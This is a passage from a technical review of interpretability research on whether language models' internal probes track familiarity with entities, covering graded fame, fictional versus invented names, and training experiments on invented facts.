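The probe clearly outperformed page views when the comparison used raw view counts, which a few extremely famous entities can dominate. When Gottesman and Geva used a logarithmic measure of views instead, the correlation between views and the accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna 13B rose from 0.37 to 0.65, almost the same as the probe's 0.66. The probe still did better in the other comparisons.

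A fine-tuning experiment suggests that the probe measures what a model has stored, even when the model fails to recall it. Researchers trained Llama 2 7B on text about one entity, then tested its knowledge of others. For 85 of these, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the probe's score barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.49. The researchers then copied the activations for each entity's name from an intermediate layer to the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers in between, and accuracy returned almost to its original level. The later layers had been preventing the model from using information it still stored. This is evidence from inside a model for the distinction between storing and recalling a fact, which Calderon and colleagues drew from answers alone.

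The probe may also be detecting an entity's type rather than the model's knowledge of it. To interpret the probe, Gottesman and Geva trained a version on the tokens that each activation promotes. Tokens that raised the predicted accuracy included "Senator", "Players", "athlet" and "Movie". The models did answer questions about politicians, sports teams and films in the sample more accurately than average, so type helps predict accuracy. But a probe that relies on type would overestimate accuracy for an obscure senator and might underestimate it for a famous chemical. Calculating the correlation separately within each type would show how much the probe depends on type.

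### Half-known entities

Ferrando and colleagues left out entities whose facts a model only partly recalled, and Obeso and colleagues left out trivia questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time. These exclusions remove the cases where a detector is most likely to fail on a new type of entity.

Suppose a probe trained on athletes gives each athlete a score equal to the share of questions the model can answer, and counts a score above 0.5 as known. On villages, its scores are 0.2 too low:

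| Questions the model can answer | Score for an athlete | Score for a village | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes, known |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.2 | Yes, unknown |
| 10% | 0.1 | -0.1 | Yes, unknown |

A test set with only the first and last rows would show perfect transfer, because the error appears only when the test includes villages that the model has only partly learned.

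Models can also get facts wrong about famous entities. Pythia 12B, one of the models Gottesman and Geva tested, correctly answered only 8 of 12 questions about George Washington. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted LLaMA-3-8B's answers by the page views of the subject. In the least viewed group, 5% of the answers were right. In the most viewed group, 52% were right, 34% were errors that had little to do with what the model had learned about the subject, and 14% were errors that did draw on it. A detector that relied on fame would miss most errors in the most viewed group. A detector that relied on the model's familiarity with the subject would probably struggle most with the 14%, because the model does recognise the subject in those cases.

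### Grading fame instead of splitting it

A graded popularity scale would restore the entities of middling fame. A researcher would sample athletes and villages at every level of fame, apply a probe trained on athletes to both, and plot its scores against fame. If the two curves coincide, fame explains the apparent difference between the types. If the curve for villages has the same shape but lies lower, villages need a different cut-off. A flat curve for villages would mean the probe doesn't detect familiarity with them at all.

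The sample must deliberately include entities at each level of fame. In the training corpus described in *LMEnt* (2025), about 4.3 million entities have at least one hyperlink pointing to them, but only 13,000 have more than 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 linked entities would include about three with more than 1,000 links.

*SpanUQ* (2026) varies fame within a single entity type, people, by testing a detector of uncertain passages in biographies written by Qwen3-14B. The AUROC was 0.953 for people with more than 100,000 page views a month and 0.937 for those with fewer than 10,000, so the detector's performance hardly depended on fame, at least for people. However, the lower group combines people with 9,000 views and people with 20, so the detector could still do badly on the most obscure people.

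The finest scale comes from *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*. Brzezinka's earlier comparison of famous and obscure Polish names used only two levels of fame. For this study he divided athletes, cities, writers and musicians into ten bands by page views, with 30 entities of each type per band. He trained probes to separate the three most viewed bands from invented names, then checked whether their scores followed page views across all the real names:

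| Model | Correlation between score and page views |
|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.35 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.57 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.11 |

In Gemma and Qwen, the probes separated real names from invented ones but hardly separated famous names from obscure ones. A test with only famous and invented names would not have shown this. The difference seems to come from training on Polish text, since PLLuM 12B's base model had a correlation of only 0.10 before the additional Polish training.

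On Brzezinka's older set of famous and obscure names, the average correlation was 0.75. Two completely separate groups would give the same correlation even with no relationship inside either group, as in the data of Mozafari and colleagues. Brzezinka did find a relationship among the famous names alone, but leaving out names of middling fame probably made the signal look more finely graded than it is.

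Accuracy also varied with fame more in some models than in others. Bielik 11B answered correctly 6% of the time in the least viewed band and 68% in the most viewed, while Qwen3-14B reached only 16% in the most viewed band. *Beyond Questions* (2026), which measures fame by the number of Wikidata statements about an entity, found a similar contrast. DeepSeek V3.2 produced 35% of the expected facts about the least popular group and 47% about the most popular, but Llama 4 Scout produced about 9% in every group. An entity's fame therefore only roughly predicts how well a particular model recalls facts about it. In Bielik 11B and Qwen3-14B, the familiarity score helped predict errors even after Brzezinka accounted for page views and entity type.

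He didn't test whether a probe trained on one type works across the bands of another. He also set the bands separately for each type, so the fifth band of cities may have far more views than the fifth band of athletes. But a researcher could use his dataset to run such a test. They could choose athletes and cities with the same number of views, ask the same question about both, train a probe on the athletes and see at which levels of fame it fails on the cities.

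## Fictional and invented entities

Papers often use the word "fictional" both for well-known characters such as Sherlock Holmes and for names that researchers make up for a test. A familiarity detector should treat the two differently, while a reality detector, which tries to tell whether something exists, should treat them alike:

| Name | Familiarity detector | Reality detector |
|---|---|---|
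| Marie Curie | Known | Real |
| Sherlock Holmes | Known | Not real |
| An obscure village | Unknown | Real |
| An invented village | Unknown | Not real |

If the model has learned nothing about either village, a reality detector could tell the real one from the invented one only by how their names look. No detector can be expected to classify both correctly on that basis, and the best output for both would be "can't tell".

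Many experiments compare only famous real names with invented ones. These differ in both familiarity and existence, so the comparison can't show which of the two a detector responds to. Let f be 1 for a known name and 0 for an unknown one, let r be 1 for a real entity and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a probe's score is

score = a·f + b·r

A probe that responds only to familiarity and one that responds only to existence would both score famous real names 1 and unfamiliar invented names 0, so these names can't show which property a probe detects. Sherlock Holmes is familiar but not real, so the first probe would score him 1 and the second 0.

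### Nikola Tesla and Ludvig von Vogelkirche

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, compared what real and invented names bring up inside Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Tuomi calls the invented names fictional. The method takes the activations at the last token of two similar prompts, subtracts one from the other, and multiplies the difference by W_U, the matrix that the model uses in its final step to score every token in the vocabulary:

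token scores = W_U (h_real − h_invented)

Whatever the two prompts have in common mostly cancels out. The highest-scoring tokens show what the real name adds, and the lowest-scoring ones show what the invented name adds. These are the results at layer 28 of 32:

| Prompt | Phi-2's continuation | Tokens that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the | Tesla coil | Tesla, alternating, electric |
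| Ludvig von Vogelkirche, born in 1859, invented the | first practical electric motor | Vog, von |
| Marie Curie, born in 1867, discovered | the elements polonium and radium | radio, Radiation, radioactive |
| Helena Brandström, born in 1871, discovered | a new species of moth | Brand, M, H |

Phi-2 gives a specific answer whether a name is real or invented, but only real names bring up related facts, while invented ones bring up pieces of the name itself. This fits the enrichment step of the recall pathway, in which the model adds attributes to the activation at a name it knows. The result was similar when Tuomi compared each name with a prompt about "a person" instead.

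Name length could have distorted the comparison. Vogelkirche's full name is seven tokens longer than Tesla's, so its last token comes later in the text, and this may account for part of the difference between the activations. Tuomi acknowledged this and repeated the test with another invented name, Halvard Kessler, in prompts with the same number of tokens as those for Tesla, Curie and Newton. The real names still brought up words such as "alternating", "Radiation" and "gravity", while Kessler's brought up "Kessler" and unrelated fragments such as "helicop". Activations also differed more between a real and an invented name (0.98, relative to the size of the activation) than between two real names (0.70), but Tuomi was more cautious about this result because length may have inflated the first figure.

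Tuomi also measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. It was between 1.5 and 2.5 for the real inventors and between 3.4 and 6.3 for the invented ones, so entropy alone would have separated them. But it was similar for a real and an invented mountain. Continuing a sentence about the height of Mount Cook in New Zealand, Phi-2 gave the correct 3,724 metres, with an entropy of 2.14. For the invented Mount Silverhorn, it made up a height of about 2,800 metres, with an entropy of 2.36. The relation may explain this, since the start of a plausible height is easy to predict for any mountain, whereas an inventor could have invented almost anything.

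Subtracting the activations did distinguish the two mountains. Mount Cook produced "volcano", "climbers" and "Peaks", while Mount Silverhorn produced only numbers such as "1100" and "1200". But Mount Cook isn't a volcano, so these words reflect the model's associations with the name and not necessarily facts it has stored. The prompts also call each mountain the tallest peak in the Southern Alps, which is true only of Mount Cook, so the Silverhorn prompt contains a false claim as well as an invented name.

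Tuomi picked the pairs by hand and analysed only Phi-2 in detail. A token missing from the top of the list may still be present in the activation, but too weakly to stand out. The exact tokens are also not very informative. In a separate test on other kinds of prompt, five copies of a small model that differed only in their random starting weights produced almost entirely different top tokens.

None of the pairs includes a well-known fictional character. The name "Sherlock Holmes" would probably bring up words such as "Watson" and "detective", as "Tesla" brings up "alternating". If so, the method shows whether a model is familiar with a name, not whether the name belongs to a real person.

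### Real, fictional and made-up entities of five types

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) separated known fictional entities from invented ones in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They wanted to know whether training a model on documents about a made-up company also makes it treat unrelated nonexistent things as real. They needed a set of entities whose status was clear, and they first tested that set on unmodified models.

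The set has 50 real, 49 fictional and 47 made-up entities, with roughly ten for each combination of type and status:

| Type | Real | Fictional | Made-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Marie Curie | Sherlock Holmes | Vayden Corliss |
| AI systems | AlphaGo | HAL 9000 | Xelytic Reasoner |
| Corporations | Toyota | Cyberdyne Systems | Juvanta Robotics |
| Places | Mount Fuji | Narnia | Brindlemoor |
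| Objects | Penicillin | The One Ring | Fostinel Serum |

The "objects" type also covers treaties and documents, so the set includes some kinds of entity that studies of recall rarely test. The fictional entities range from Harry Potter to less famous ones such as Weyland-Yutani, the company in the *Alien* films. The set has no group of obscure real entities.

To measure whether a model treats Narnia as real, the researchers gave it prompts such as "Is Narnia real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

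score = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

They adjusted the probabilities for answers with several tokens, and averaged the score over seven wordings and several system prompts. The averages below come from a subset with 40 entities per group:

| Model | Real | Fictional | Made-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 91.3% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.3% | 8.4% | 21.2% |

The scores depend on whether an entity exists, not on how familiar it is, because the well-known fictional entities score far from the real ones. Llama was also more confident that the fictional entities aren't real than that the made-up ones aren't. This makes sense, since its training data describes Narnia as coming from a series of novels but contains no evidence that Brindlemoor doesn't exist.

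The separation is clean partly because of how the researchers built the test. They tried fifteen wordings and kept those that separated real from made-up entities by more than 50 percentage points. One rejected wording, "In truth, Narnia is" followed by "real" or "not real", didn't separate them at all. They also dropped five candidate entities that Llama put on the wrong side of 50%.

For most of the seven wordings, the two possible answers together typically had a probability below 5%, so the score often compares two words the model was unlikely to use. Nutter and colleagues therefore also let the models reply freely and had another language model judge whether each reply treated the entity as real. The groups were even further apart on this measure, with averages of 99% for real, 2% for fictional and 11% for made-up entities in Llama. The judge marked replies such as "not a widely recognized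 entity" as unknown, and the researchers left these out of the averages. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring belief in existence, but they would be the most interesting replies for research on familiarity, because a model that doesn't recognise Brindlemoor can hardly give a better answer.

The researchers also trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones, using translations, comparisons of numbers, general facts and facts about cities. They then applied it to four statements about each entity. These are the correct answers:

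| Statement | Marie Curie | Sherlock Holmes | Vayden Corliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| … exists in the real world | True | False | False |
| … is fictional | False | True | True |
| … exists in reality, in fiction, or in legend | True | True | False |
| … is nonexistent both in reality and in fiction | False | False | True |

The score is the average probability of "true", reversed for the second and fourth statements. A perfect probe would give Curie 1, Holmes 0.5 and Corliss 0. In the unmodified Llama model, the averages were 0.71 for real, 0.51 for fictional and 0.42 for made-up entities. The order is right, but the averages are much closer together than they should be.

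The probe separated real entities from fictional ones less well than from invented ones. But even a perfect probe would show a smaller gap for fictional entities, because half of the statements are about existence in the real world and the other half also count existence in fiction. Reporting the two halves separately would give one score for reality and another that is closer to a measure of familiarity.

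Individual scores suggest that the models' treatment of fiction isn't limited to people. In Qwen, Harry Potter scored 1% and Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, scored 3%. The set had only about ten entities per combination, so it could reveal only large differences between types. Some differences might also come from the word "real". A model asked about a virtual assistant might reply that the assistant isn't a real person, which doesn't mean that the assistant doesn't exist. The researchers told the judge to count such replies as "real".

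### Training models on invented facts

Researchers also train models on text about invented entities, such as a made-up country. They can then decide exactly what the text contains and how often it appears in training, and they can be fairly sure that the model hadn't learned the facts before. They rarely know how often, or in what words, a model's training data described a real country such as France.

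Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, used this control to separate two things that a model normally learns together, namely a fact and how to produce it in response to different prompts. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, in two stages:

1. One copy read 1,000 invented facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other read the same facts in five forms, including questions and entries such as "Capital of A: B."
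2. Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all as statements. They saw each fact about eleven times.

The researchers tested both copies on the new facts with a list-style prompt, "- Capital of X:", that neither had seen in training. The copy trained only on statements never gave the right capital, while the other gave it for 97.7% of the facts. Both were almost always right when the prompt was a statement.

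In another run, the models learned five relations together. These are the shares of correct answers in the list form:

| Relation | Type of entity | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Country | 0.2% | 97.0% |
| Currency | Country | 0.4% | 98.9% |
| Population | Country | 3.8% | 99.1% |
| Founder | Organisation | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| Birth year | Person | 34.4% | 98.2% |

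Jang and colleagues attribute the higher figure for birth years to how readily the model produces a year after a colon. Fame can't explain the difference, as it could in a comparison of real people with real countries, because the model read about people, countries and organisations equally often. But only the people have birth years, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of entity type from that of the relation.

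Activation patching traced the list form's failure to the answer position. Replacing the activation there with the one from the statement prompt raised accuracy from 0% to 96%. Activations from prompts about another country or about a currency worked almost as well (95% each). Replacing the activation at the country's name had no effect. The model had stored the fact and processed the name well enough, but the list form left the answer position in a state that didn't lead to the answer. This is a controlled example of Calderon and colleagues' distinction between storing a fact and recalling it.

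Most of the effect came from a single direction, which also worked across types of entity. For capitals, adding a direction built from country names raised accuracy to 92.1%, and one built from people's names raised it to 91.0%. This is weak evidence that the model represents countries and people with a shared component, because the direction mostly captures how a prompt ends. It is the difference between prompts that end in "is" and prompts that end in a colon, and the versions built from countries and from people were practically identical (cosine similarity 1.000).

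The invented facts are also much more uniform than real ones. Each has one short answer, and the model reads all the new facts of one relation in the same sentence template. In the main experiments, every capital starts with a different token, so the first token is enough to identify it. Each birth year is a single token.

Texts about France, by contrast, deal with wars, food and football, and many never mention Paris. Real facts also help predict one another. Someone born in Lyon probably speaks French, and a country's name often suggests its language. A model can't work out the capital of an invented country from anything else it has learned, so it has to memorise each country's capital separately. No invented country is more famous than another, either, unless the researchers vary how often each one appears in the dataset.

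Jang and colleagues acknowledge that learning from natural text may involve other mechanisms, and that what a model already knows about a form of prompt affects the results. The copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained only on statements got 60% of the capitals right in the list form, so the complete failure in Pythia-410M is partly specific to that model.

### Invented names as a test of "unknown"

Invented names are convenient test items because the researcher doesn't have to check what the model knows about them. Questions about them also have no right answer, so a lucky guess can't make an unknown entity look known. But the names need to look real without belonging to anyone, and the more realistic a name is, the more likely it is to belong to someone.

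An invented name that surely belongs to no one often looks odd. Few people would take "Xelytic Reasoner" or "Ixalara Institute" for a familiar name, and the fantasy names in Ferrando and colleagues' examples have the same problem. In Brzezinka's data, short letter sequences were enough to separate many real names from invented ones. The form of a name can also show that it is invented. The real AI systems in Nutter and colleagues' set mostly have short names such as BERT, Siri and Whisper, while many of the made-up ones contain a description, as in "Sabrius Language Model". A detector could learn this pattern for AI systems and then fail on people, whose real and made-up names both consist of a first name and a surname.

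A more natural name, however, may already belong to someone or something real. The Silberhorn, German for "silver horn", is one of the highest peaks in New Zealand's Southern Alps, so Tuomi's Mount Silverhorn may not be entirely new to a model. Nutter and colleagues trained Llama on documents about an invented AI system called PRISM-4 and its maker, Nexus Research. Before this training, Llama gave these plausible names an average score of 56%, compared with 21% for the made-up names in the table above. (In the paper's main results, the averages were 39% and 17%.) The average for the plausible names covers only five phrases about the same system and company, but it suggests that ordinary-sounding names can pass as real.

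Nutter and colleagues searched the web for each made-up name and found no match, but this can't rule out that the name occurs in a model's training text. Counting occurrences in the training text, as Srinivas and colleagues did, is a more direct check.

Another problem is that Nutter and colleagues filtered the names by the model's own answers. Four of the five candidates they dropped were made-up names that Llama rated more likely real than not. Those four were about 8% of the 51 made-up candidates, and presumably the most convincing. Dropping them was sensible for tracking changes in belief, but a detector would score better on the remaining names than on a fresh sample.

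An invented name also calls for a different answer from an obscure one. If a user asks for the mayor of an obscure village, the model should say it doesn't know, but if the village is invented, the model should ideally question whether the village exists. A test that uses only invented names can't show whether a model would wrongly deny the existence of real villages missing from its training data.

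Training a model on invented facts could avoid the spelling problem. A researcher could make up 200 plausible athletes, pick 100 at random, and train a model on a few facts about each of those. A familiarity detector should then score these 100 as known and the others as unknown. Because the 100 were picked at random, spelling and length would differ between the two groups only by chance. Researchers could do the same for villages, drugs and laws, using the same number of facts and repetitions for each type. It is unclear whether a model represents athletes it learned about in a short round of extra training the same way as those it read about in its much longer original training.

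### What known fictional entities would add

Well-known fictional entities are easier to test, because models have already learned about them. They also help separate the effects of odd spelling and unfamiliarity. "Tatooine", the desert planet in *Star Wars*, looks as strange as the invented name "Brindlemoor", but it appears many times in a model's training data. A detector is probably responding to spelling if it marks both names as unknown, and to familiarity if it marks only "Brindlemoor".

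Among the studies of activations discussed so far, only Nutter and colleagues treat known fictional entities as a separate group, and their measures concern whether entities exist. Fictional entities sometimes appear in larger datasets. For example, Hernandez and colleagues tested their linear formula on the next evolution of a Pokémon, and it did poorly. But this relation has no counterpart among real entities, so the result doesn't show whether fiction was the reason.

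A good first step would be to apply Brzezinka's probes for famous and invented names to fictional characters who are well known in Poland. High scores would suggest that the probes measure familiarity, and low scores that they measure whether the entity exists. Researchers could also test minor characters from little-read novels for comparison, since these are both fictional and unfamiliar and usually have natural names.

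Fictional characters could also be used to test whether a model recalls facts differently when the person never existed. Hercule Poirot, Agatha Christie's detective, is Belgian, and so is the cyclist Eddy Merckx. The prompt "The nationality of Hercule Poirot is" therefore has the same relation and answer as the one about Merckx. A researcher could take a few dozen such pairs, matched by fame, patch the activation at each name, and compare the layers in which it controls the answer. Names shared with real people would need care. Ian Fleming, for instance, took the name James Bond from a real ornithologist.
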